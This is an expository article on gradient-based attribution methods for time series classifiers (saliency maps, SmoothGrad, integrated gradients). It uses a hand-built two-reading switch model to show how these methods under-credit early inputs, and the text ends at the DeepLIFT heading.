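# Gradient-based attribution methods and their weakness on long-range temporal structure

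## Time series classifiers and what an attribution claims

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, the attribution, for its contribution to that output. They calculate these numbers from the network's derivatives, or from a close substitute, which can be computed for all parts of the input together. The four families in common use are saliency maps, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient-using members of the SHAP family. Work on time series has largely borrowed methods first built for images, as Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2020) noted in *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification*. Unlike an image, a time series has a temporal order, and the value that determines the output may lie hundreds of steps before the end. The methods may then assign that value too little attribution, or none.

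### The grid and the classifier

A multivariate time series records several quantities over time. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026), an archive of datasets for testing classifiers, includes one recorded during test drives in a 2002 Renault Twingo. The car's diagnostics port supplied eight signals, among them engine speed, coolant temperature and throttle position, and on some drives the experimenters injected a fault such as erroneous ignition. Each case is a 300-second segment, stored as a grid with T = 300 rows (time steps) and D = 8 columns (channels), or 2,400 cells. A cell is the smallest unit that an attribution method scores.

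The Twingo grid is fairly small. The archive's 133 datasets run from 8 to 17,984 time steps and from 2 to 1,345 channels, and 41 of them have more than 500 steps. Over three quarters come from motion sensors or from biosignals such as brain and heart recordings. The longest series track the movements of roundworms on six channels, so each has 107,904 cells. The problems that are hard to explain are those with a long-range dependency, where the output depends on an input many time steps before the model produces it. Length alone does not make a problem hard to explain, since the informative part of a long recording may be at the very end.

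A classifier takes the whole grid and returns one number per class, called the class score, here one for "fault" and one for "no fault". There are two conventions for this score. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) adapts integrated gradients to time series and uses probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the raw scores before the softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities.

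The choice between explaining a class's raw score and explaining its softmax probability can change an attribution's sign. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built an image network that counts coloured pixels, with one class per colour. A pixel of any other colour has no effect on a class's raw score, but it lowers the class's probability after the softmax because the probabilities must sum to one.

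### What the scores measure

An attribution for a time series is a grid of the same shape as the input, with one score per cell for a chosen class. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks cells that raise the class score and blue marks cells that lower it. This convention requires signed scores. Unsigned scores give only the size of the effect, so a pressure spike that raises the score for a fault and a steady engine speed that lowers it can look equally bright.

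The gradient of a class score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score changes when that cell's value changes slightly and all other cells stay fixed. A cell's contribution, by contrast, is how much of the difference in output between the actual input and a baseline is due to that cell. The baseline is a reference input that represents "no signal".

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between gradients and contributions with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money adds far more capital when it goes into x2. If the investor put 1,000 into x1 and 10 into x2, then x1 contributed 1,050 and x2 contributed 100, measured against a baseline of zero. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but someone who reads the gradients as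 contributions will name the wrong investment as the main source of the capital.

Jang and colleagues note that the usual baseline for time series is zero everywhere. Sarpong and Commey list others, including the average of the data and examples from the training set. What zero means depends on how the analyst prepared the data. In unshifted data, a coolant temperature of zero degrees means a cold engine, which is itself informative. If the analyst centered each channel at zero, the baseline instead represents a car whose eight signals stay at their averages for five minutes. The contributions change with the analyst's choice of baseline.

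### How an early reading reaches the output

A cell can contribute only if its value has some route to the output, and network designs differ in the routes they offer.

A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time, computing a vector called the hidden state from the previous state and the new readings. If the network classifies the series after step 300, information from step 1 has to persist through 299 updates to affect the result. Plain recurrent networks retain such early information poorly. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) states that training credits recent inputs most and that the earliest inputs are hidden from the final states.

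The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory and three gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. (The literature calls this memory the cell state; it has nothing to do with the cells of the grid.) The update is short:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

An output gate then controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. With the forget gate near 1, old content stays almost intact from step to step. The first LSTMs had no forget gate. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared eight variants over 5,400 experimental runs and found that the forget gate and the output activation function were the two most critical components. A network cannot always leave the forget gate open, though. If it kept everything and added new content at every step, the memory would become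 a mixture of everything, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. A working LSTM therefore discards some content, and a reading that it has fully discarded no longer affects the output.

A temporal convolutional network slides small filters along the series. In the version that Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) describe in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, each filter uses only present and past steps. Deeper layers space these steps further apart (1, 2, 4 and so on), so the range of inputs that can affect an output grows exponentially with depth. With filters of width 3, three layers cover 15 time steps, and covering the whole roundworm recording from its last step would take 14 layers. Inputs outside the range have no influence on that step's output, so their correct attribution is zero.

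A transformer connects all time steps directly. For each step, its self-attention layers compute a weighted average over the representations of all steps, with weights that depend on how well the steps' contents match. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) compares the longest path a signal must travel between two positions in different types of layer. The length of this path is constant for self-attention, grows with the logarithm of the sequence length for dilated convolutions, and grows in proportion to the sequence length for recurrent layers. Because an average ignores order, transformers also add a position code to each step's representation.

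The older theory of fading gradients is mostly about recurrent networks, but few new classifiers are recurrent. Middlehurst and colleagues counted 54 new methods that were published in 2025 and tested on the archive's predecessor. Sixteen were transformers, 12 were foundation models (general-purpose networks, often pretrained), 7 were convolutional and 1 was recurrent. The count is rough, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that a weakness specific to recurrent networks affects few new designs.

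### Three questions that look like one

Suppose an ignition fault in the Twingo leaves a trace at second 20 and another at second 280, and an attribution marks only second 280. The attribution may still be correct, because the model may not use every cell that carries signal in the data. If the model learned to detect the fault from the late trace alone, second 20 should score zero. The method is wrong only when the cells it marks differ from the cells the model uses.

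| Cell carries signal | Model uses it | Method scores it high | Verdict on the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | correct |
| yes | no | yes | wrong, though the map looks right |
| no | yes | yes | correct; the model learned something spurious |
| yes | yes | no | wrong |

Models sometimes ignore informative parts of their input. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on artificial images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using the edge objects alone. They connect this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many models can be equally accurate while using different information. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, warn that the same can happen with time series, as do Jang and colleagues. The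 risk should, if anything, be greater there. Coolant temperature at second 120 contains nearly all the information in the reading at second 121, so a model could base the same prediction on many interchangeable sets of cells.

Faithfulness is the standard term for agreement between an attribution and the model it describes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model.

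Some users do want to know about the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the application should determine whether an attribution describes the model or the data, and they show that credit risk and biological discovery call for different choices. This is reasonable, but it makes it more important to state which question an attribution is meant to answer. A low score for an early cell may describe the classifier accurately even if a biologist hoped to find an early warning sign there.

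It is harder to determine what a model uses than what an experimenter put into the data. The common approach is to alter part of the input and observe how the output changes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) states the underlying assumption that changing important time points should change the prediction substantially, while changing irrelevant ones should barely affect it. This assumption can fail with a trained network because an altered input may resemble nothing in the training data.

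### The switch model

Zhang and colleagues got around the problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they knew what it used. The same can be done on a far smaller scale, with a model of two readings:

f(x1, x2) = tanh(5·x1)·x2

Here f is a class score before any conversion to a probability. The early reading x1 determines whether the late reading x2 affects f. In the car, x1 might record that the engine had warmed up, and x2 might record a later jump in fuel trim, which indicates a fault only in a warm engine. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at 1 for large positive inputs.

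The input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and the output at the input is tanh(5) = 0.9999. Removing a reading means replacing it with its baseline value. Removing x1 gives f(0, 1) = 0, and removing x2 gives f(1, 0) = 0, so an output near 1 requires both readings. We know exactly how the model behaves on these altered inputs because its formula is known everywhere.

Halving x2 to 0.5 lowers the output to about 0.5, but with x1 halved instead, the output is still 0.9866 because the switch is almost fully on at x1 = 0.5.

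Multiplying a signal by a switch is a simplified version of how an LSTM gate multiplies new content. The LSTM's own gates use a sigmoid, which is half open at zero, whereas the tanh used here closes the switch completely. The switch reading, x1, is part of the input, and the output is zero without it, which is a reason to give it some credit. Arras and colleagues, however, hold that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves, and on that view one might want to give x2 all the credit. The model has no time steps between the two readings, so it cannot reproduce a gradient that fades over hundreds of updates.

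Removing either x1 or x2 alone lowers the output by 0.9999, and the two drops add up to twice the output to be explained. Any method whose scores must add up to the output therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the product x1·x2 to show that two attributions of such a model can differ without either being wrong, because each is based on a different comparison. An uneven split between x1 and x2 therefore doesn't prove a fault, but a contribution near zero for x1, measured from (0, 0), is a fault because the model used that reading.

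## Saliency maps from plain gradients

The simplest gradient-based attribution is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class score, and called the result a saliency map. They start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any one image a linear function approximates its score (the first-order Taylor expansion), and that function's weights are the derivatives of the score at that image. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already proposed using derivatives to explain classifiers in general, though they differentiated the class probability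 rather than the class score.

Terminology varies between papers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language processing, calls the plain gradient "sensitivity" and reserves "saliency" for the gradient multiplied by the input.

### One backward pass

A network is a chain of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and tanh functions, each with a known derivative. The software first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the class score to the input, multiplying by the derivative of each operation. Where one value fed several later operations, the software adds the contributions from all of them. The backward pass ends with the derivative of the class score with respect to every input cell. Training uses the same procedure to find how the error depends on the network's weights, but the weights stay fixed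 when the software computes a saliency map.

The switch model, f = tanh(5·x1)·x2, is small enough to do by hand at the input (1, 1):

1. The forward pass gives 5·x1 = 5, then tanh(5) = 0.9999, then f = 0.9999 × 1 = 0.9999.
2. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. The gradient for x2 is therefore tanh(5) = 0.9999, and the gradient for the output of the tanh is x2 = 1.
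3. The derivative of tanh at 5 is 1 − tanh²(5), or about 0.00018.
4. Multiplying by 5 gives the gradient for x1, which is 5(1 − tanh²(5)), or about 0.0009.

*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, reports that calculating all these derivatives together takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much. A more recent textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), says four to five times is common. Neither multiple grows with the number of cells. An analyst who nudged one cell at a time would have to run the Twingo classifier 2,401 times to get the same map, and a classifier of the roundworm recordings 107,905 times. Calculating the derivatives together does require extra memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them.

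Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score. A softmax probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, and its gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two raw scores. At p = 0.999, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, so every cell in a confidently classified recording gets a very small value. This scaling doesn't change the ranking of cells within the recording, but it makes their values unsuitable for comparison with those from a less confidently classified recording.

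### Small changes and saturation

The two gradients of the switch model are exact, but they describe only very small changes. Lowering x2 by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.01, while lowering x1 by the same amount lowers the output by about 0.00001. The saliency map therefore gives the late reading about 1,100 times the score of the early one, although removing either one would reduce the output to zero.

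The reason becomes visible when x1 varies and x2 stays at 1:

| x1 | Output | Gradient for x1 | Gradient for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 3.93 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.13 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

Nearly all of the rise in the output happens before x1 reaches 0.5. By x1 = 1 the function is flat, so the derivative there barely reflects the earlier rise, an effect called saturation. In the top row, where the switch is off, the map is reversed and assigns all of the attribution to x1.

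Saturation shrinks the gradient most for the inputs that switch a model's output most sharply. Replacing the 5 in the switch model with a 10 makes the switch sharper. The output at (1, 1) hardly changes, and removing x1 still brings it to zero, but the gradient for x1 drops from 0.0009 to less than 0.0000001.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this complaint into a formal requirement. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Their counterexample for plain gradients is a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, though its output is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. The switch model technically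 meets the requirement because 0.0009 is not zero, but the difference would be invisible on a heat map.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that the gates of LSTMs commonly use sigmoid or tanh functions, whose gradients are close to zero at high or low inputs even when those inputs are very significant. A gate that is firmly open or shut still controls what passes through it, but small changes to the inputs that set it make almost no difference. This can happen within a single time step, so it is a separate problem from the fading of gradients over many steps, although both can shrink the gradient for an early input.

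The saliency map of the switch model gives the early reading a low score. This is correct for small changes, since the reading could drop by a third and the output would barely move. It would be wrong to conclude that the model did not use the early reading. Ancona and colleagues call gradients "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. Heat maps of the two look alike, which makes the misreading easy.

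### Absolute values and gradient times input

Write g(t, d) for the gradient of the class score with respect to the cell at time step t in channel d. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues uses its size:

absolute gradient = |g(t, d)|

For colour images they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. This makes sense for red, green and blue, which together describe one spot, but in a time series it would hide which sensor mattered. *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies input gradients and three other methods to a fault classifier for light aircraft, with 2,048 time steps and 15 sensor channels, to find both the suspect sensor and the critical stretch of the flight. An analyst could rank the sensors by adding up each one's absolute gradients over time, but absolute values cannot cancel, so a long run of small, meaningless gradients can outweigh a short,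 real signal.

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, which is why Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods. The sign of a gradient is also easy to misread. It shows whether a higher reading would raise or lower the score, not whether the actual reading counts for or against the class. For example, a below-average coolant temperature pushes the score up where the gradient is negative.

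Multiplying by the reading itself takes care of that:

gradient times input = x(t, d) · g(t, d)

This variant also needs just one backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, so it estimates the input's contribution relative to a fixed baseline of zero. It is still used on time series. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies it to brain recordings of 400 time steps to score individual electrodes, which Grad-CAM, the coarser method in the same study, could not do.

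Multiplying the gradient by the input changes the scores a great deal. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic set of three equations used as a toy model in weather research. Across 500 states of the system, the signed scores from plain gradients were nearly uncorrelated with those from gradient times input and related methods (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02).

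Multiplying the gradient by the input also means that a cell with the value zero always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, regard this as an undesirable side effect because, if black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background. Higgs and colleagues defend it for centred data, arguing that a reading at its average should get little credit for moving the prediction away from the average one. Their defence works only where the average is a sensible point of comparison. In raw coordinates, their own system never visits the all-zero state.

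Multiplying by the input does not help for the switch model. Both readings equal 1, so the scores are still 0.0009 and 0.9999. Gradient times input estimates that the output would fall by 0.0009 without x1, but it would actually fall by 0.9999. Because these scores are meant to be contributions, the near-zero score for x1 is now an error. Checking the total would not reveal it, because the two scores add up to 1.0008, within a tenth of a percent of the output. Sarpong and Commey state that the total matches the change in output only for linear models. This is slightly too strict, since it also matches for ReLU networks without constant terms, but most trained networks are neither, so the total is not guaranteed to match.

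Shrikumar and colleagues show a similar failure in a convolutional network trained on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, while negative sequences contained only one of them, once or twice. The network separated the classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Gradient times input missed the GATA pattern, while their own method, DeepLIFT, marked both. A network could hardly separate these classes without using both patterns, so the failure is probably in the attribution method rather than the network. However, Shrikumar and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the advantage of their own method.

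### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps are often speckled, with high scores on scattered cells that look random. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the derivative itself fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They added noise to an image so gradually, and in such small amounts, that a person could not tell the end point from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. A derivative at one exact point then tells the analyst little, and an average over the neighbourhood should tell more:

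SmoothGrad = (1/n) · [g(t, d) at x + e1, plus g(t, d) at x + e2, … plus g(t, d) at x + en]

Each of e1 to en is a separately drawn grid of Gaussian noise. The method needs n backward passes instead of one. Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps hardly changed beyond n = 50, and that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of the data worked best. They judged this by eye on images because there was no known correct answer to compare the maps with.

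According to Sarpong and Commey, averaging the signed gradients estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output over the noise. If absolute values are taken before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Smoothing also introduces error. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs, and that this can account for up to about 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map. On a time series, adding independent noise to every cell also turns a smooth temperature curve into a jagged one that no engine would produce.

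SmoothGrad could in principle relieve saturation, since some noisy copies land where the function is still steep, but in the switch model too few do. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 and a very large n, the score for x1 rises about sevenfold to 0.0065, while the score for x2 is 0.9993, about 150 times larger. Only about 0.6% of the copies have x1 below 0.5, where most of the response lies. Much stronger noise would put more copies in that region, but the scores would then be those of a heavily blurred model.

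### Where local sensitivity is the right measure

None of these difficulties arise for a linear model. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so it predicts the effect of a change of any size, and gradient times input gives each input's exact contribution relative to an input of zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also give these same scores for a linear model. For any model, plain gradients have what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that return the same output for every input get the same map, even if their internal structures differ. Plain gradients also don't need a baseline, which is awkward to choose for sensor data.

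Plain gradients are the right tool when the decision concerns small changes. An engineer deciding which of the Twingo's sensors need careful calibration wants to know how a slight error in each reading would change the fault score, and slight errors in a saturated reading have little effect on it. Baehrens and colleagues had drug discovery in mind, where chemists decide how to modify a compound to improve its properties. Attackers use the same derivatives to look for the smallest change that will fool a classifier.

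Weather forecasters have used this quantity for decades. They call it adjoint sensitivity, the effect of a small change in today's atmosphere on a chosen feature of the forecast. Higgs and colleagues review several uses, including two that involve GraphCast, an AI weather model. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradients to find corrections to the starting conditions, which cut ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast's gradients with those of a conventional physical model. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, but they overestimated the effect of moisture by an order of magnitude because GraphCast itself represented the atmosphere incorrectly.

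## Integrated gradients

Gradient times input uses the slope of the class score only at the actual input, so it goes wrong when the score is flat there. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The average therefore includes the gradients from any part of the line where the score rose. Economists know the same calculation as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, which dates from 1974 and divides the cost of a project among its participants.

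### The formula and why the scores add up

Let F be the class score, x the input and x' the baseline. A number α between 0 and 1 marks a position on the line, where the input is x' + α(x − x'). With a zero baseline, all time steps shrink together, as Jang and colleagues note: at α = 0.5 every reading in the recording has half its value. The score of a cell is

IG(t, d) = (x(t, d) − x'(t, d)) · ∫ g(t, d) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

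where g(t, d) is the gradient for that cell at position α. Since α covers a length of 1, the integral is simply the average gradient along the line.

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), on which plain gradients failed, shows the effect. Its gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from the baseline 0 to the input 2, and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

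The scores of all cells sum to F(x) − F(x'). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the line, the class score is a function h(α) of one number. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum over all cells of each cell's difference from the baseline times its gradient. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x'). Integrating the sum cell by cell gives the integrated gradients, so they add up to the same value.

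The proof requires the gradient to exist along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that F is differentiable almost everywhere, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a case where that isn't enough. The function max(x1, x2) isn't differentiable where x1 = x2, so it has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A layer that takes the maximum of two neighbouring readings would have the same problem whenever the readings are identical, which is common for a slow signal like coolant temperature. Software then splits the credit between them by convention.

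### What the axioms guarantee

Completeness implies the sensitivity requirement that plain gradients violate. If the input differs from the baseline in only one cell, that cell receives the whole difference in output and every other cell scores zero. Integrated gradients is also implementation-invariant, because the only information its formula uses from the network is the gradients of the function the network computes.

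Two further axioms are linearity and "dummy". Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. Dummy means that a cell with no effect on the output, whatever the other cells contain, scores zero. Dummy is valuable for long recordings because it prevents any of the output from being attributed to readings the network can't use.

A cell that the model uses can also score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is the smaller value, so it receives the entire output of 1 and x2 receives nothing. Yet setting x2 to its baseline of 0 would reduce the output to 0. This breaks no axiom, because sensitivity covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in a single cell, and a real recording usually differs in nearly all of them.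 Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective whether this split is better than an equal one.

They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy a set of axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved uniqueness from different sets of axioms. These proofs show that no other method of its kind satisfies the same axioms, but they do not show that the scores reflect what a network uses. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the straight-line integration path has no guarantee of faithfulness.

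### Approximating the integral in m steps

In practice, software replaces the integral with the average of m gradients at evenly spaced points:

IG(t, d) ≈ (x(t, d) − x'(t, d)) · (1/m) · [g(t, d) at α = 1/m, plus g(t, d) at α = 2/m, … plus g(t, d) at α = 1]

Each gradient takes one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though a highly nonlinear LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x'), so users can check the total and increase the number of steps, m, if it doesn't match. Captum, a software library for attribution, uses 50 steps by default, according to its manual page *Integrated Gradients*. It returns the discrepancy, which it calls the "convergence delta", only on request.

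The number of steps needed depends on the model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps on language models and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but 1,000 for Qwen.

The check has a blind spot. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the discrepancy equals the numerical error in the total. Errors in individual cells can still cancel, as they do in the switch model, f = tanh(5·x1)·x2, at the input (1, 1):

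| Steps m | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 1.0008 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.993 | 1.027 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.944 | 1.063 |
| 50 | 0.138 | 0.871 | 1.010 |
| Exact integral | 0.139 | 0.861 | 1.000 |

With a single step, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input, so it passes the check even though its score for x1 is about 150 times too small. With five steps, the score for x1 is much better, but the result falls outside a 5% tolerance.

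*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains Earth-system models, adds a second test that catches such cases. The test computes the scores with m steps and again with 2m, then measures how well the two sets correlate. In the switch model, going from one step to two multiplies the score of x1 by 37, a clear sign that one step was too few.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error that comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the line from baseline to input crosses a finite number of boundaries, and the gradient is constant between them. They located these boundaries and calculated the integral exactly. On three image classifiers, step counts that satisfied the completeness check still gave scores with average relative errors of 25 to 45%. The trapezoidal rule, which weights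 the sampled gradients differently, was more accurate with fewer steps.

### The early reading in the switch model

At position α on the line, both readings equal α. The gradient for x2 is tanh(5α), and the gradient for x1 is 5α(1 − tanh²(5α)). Their integrals have closed forms:

score of x2 = (1/5)·ln cosh 5 = 0.861

score of x1 = tanh 5 − (1/5)·ln cosh 5 = 0.139

The early reading now shows up on a heat map, but it gets less than a sixth of the credit the late reading gets, even though the model needs both.

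This happens because the switch turns on early along the line, when x2 is still small, and turning it on raises the output only in proportion to x2 at that point. In the first half of the line, x1 receives 0.131 and x2 receives 0.363. In the second half, the switch is already on, so x1 receives only another 0.008, while x2 receives another 0.499. The score of x1 is in effect the average value of x2 while the switch is turning on.

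A sharper switch turns on even earlier. With a general steepness k in place of 5, the score becomes

score of x1 = tanh k − (1/k)·ln cosh k

For large k, tanh k is close to 1 and ln cosh k is close to k − ln 2, so the score is approximately (ln 2)/k and tends to zero. This calculation uses an invented model and is not a published finding.

| Steepness k | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Output | Output without x1 |
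|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.434 | 0.762 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0 |

A steep switch is a simple stand-in for a network that stores an early event firmly, so that small disturbances don't erase it. Integrated gradients gives the event less credit as the network stores it more firmly. A stronger signal also reduces the credit, because only the product of k and x1 matters. With k = 5, doubling the early reading to 2 leaves the output almost unchanged but halves the reading's score to 0.069.

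The scores add up to the output in every row, so they all pass the completeness check. The split at k = 5 is uneven but defensible. At k = 50, an indispensable reading gets only 1.4% of the credit, which a user would probably dismiss as noise. Integrated gradients still does far better than the plain gradient, whose value for x1 shrinks exponentially with k. These exact numbers would not apply to a trained LSTM, where each gate depends on many readings and may be partly open at the baseline.

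### Other paths and weightings

The straight line is one of many possible paths. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, note that all path methods share completeness and differ only in the path. In the switch model, the path can determine which input is credited with the whole output. If x1 is raised to 1 first, the output doesn't change until x2 is raised, so x2 gets all the credit, and if x2 is raised first, x1 gets it all. Both pairs of scores satisfy completeness.

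Most variants keep the straight line and change how much each part of it counts. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that the class score of one image classifier, Inception-v3, completed 90% of its rise by α = 0.28 on average. But the remaining, nearly flat stretch produced attributions about 2.5 times as large overall as the first stretch did, so they stopped the integral at the 90% point. On three image classifiers, the resulting attributions did better in tests that remove highly ranked pixels.

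In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) instead multiply each gradient by the rate at which the class score is changing at that point. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) draw baselines at random from the line and average the results. They prove that this is equivalent to multiplying the gradient at α by the probability that the baseline lies before α. With uniform sampling that probability is α, so gradients near the original baseline count for little. If the gradients contain independent random noise, this weighting cuts the variance of the scores to a third. The scores add up to the output minus the average output along the line, so they no longer satisfy standard completeness.

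In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) split each small rise in output among the inputs using a softmax of their squared gradients, with a temperature that controls how even the split is. They found that a temperature of 3 worked well across several image classifiers.

Applying these rules to the switch model with k = 5 gives the following splits:

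| Rule | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total | Share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard integrated gradients | 0.139 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 14% |
| Stop at 90% of the rise (Miglani and colleagues) | 0.138 | 0.762 | 0.900 | 15% |
| Weight by rate of change (Walker and colleagues) | 0.143 | 0.900 | 1.043 | 14% |
| Weight by α (Kamalov and colleagues) | 0.033 | 0.484 | 0.516 | 6% |
| Softmax, temperature 3 (Myana and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 43% |

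The two rules that target saturation barely change the split between x1 and x2. They detect saturation by flat output, but x2 keeps raising the output to the end of the line, even where the switch is flat. Weighting by α more than halves the share of x1, because it discounts the part of the line where the switch turns on. Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps completeness for a non-decreasing function on an increasing path. The switch model meets both conditions, but the total under their method is still 1.043.

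The softmax rule's apparent large improvement is misleading because the rule raises the weight of every input, including those the model does not use. If a third reading had no effect on the model's output, the softmax would still assign it a positive weight. At temperature 3, that weight would be about 0.30, the same as for x1. A temperature close to zero removes this problem but gives x1 almost no weight.

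Kim and colleagues change the path. They use singular value decomposition, a way of writing a grid as a sum of simple patterns, to split the difference between input and baseline into components, and they add the largest component first. They tested this on images. A recording with a single channel has only one component, so the path is still a straight line and the scores do not change. This also applies to the switch model if its two readings are two time steps of one channel.

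Michiels and colleagues route the path along a causal graph, so that an upstream input gets credit for its effect on downstream inputs. On simulated gene data, this identified the regulating genes better than existing methods. For a time series, the natural graph runs from earlier readings to later ones. If each unit of x1 typically raised x2 by half a unit, half of the late reading's score would move to the early one, for a new split of 0.569 to 0.431. However, the method violates the dummy axiom, because an early reading that the network does not use would still receive credit if it influenced a later reading that the network uses. A high score could therefore reflect how the engine behaves rather than how the classifier works.

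## DeepLIFT

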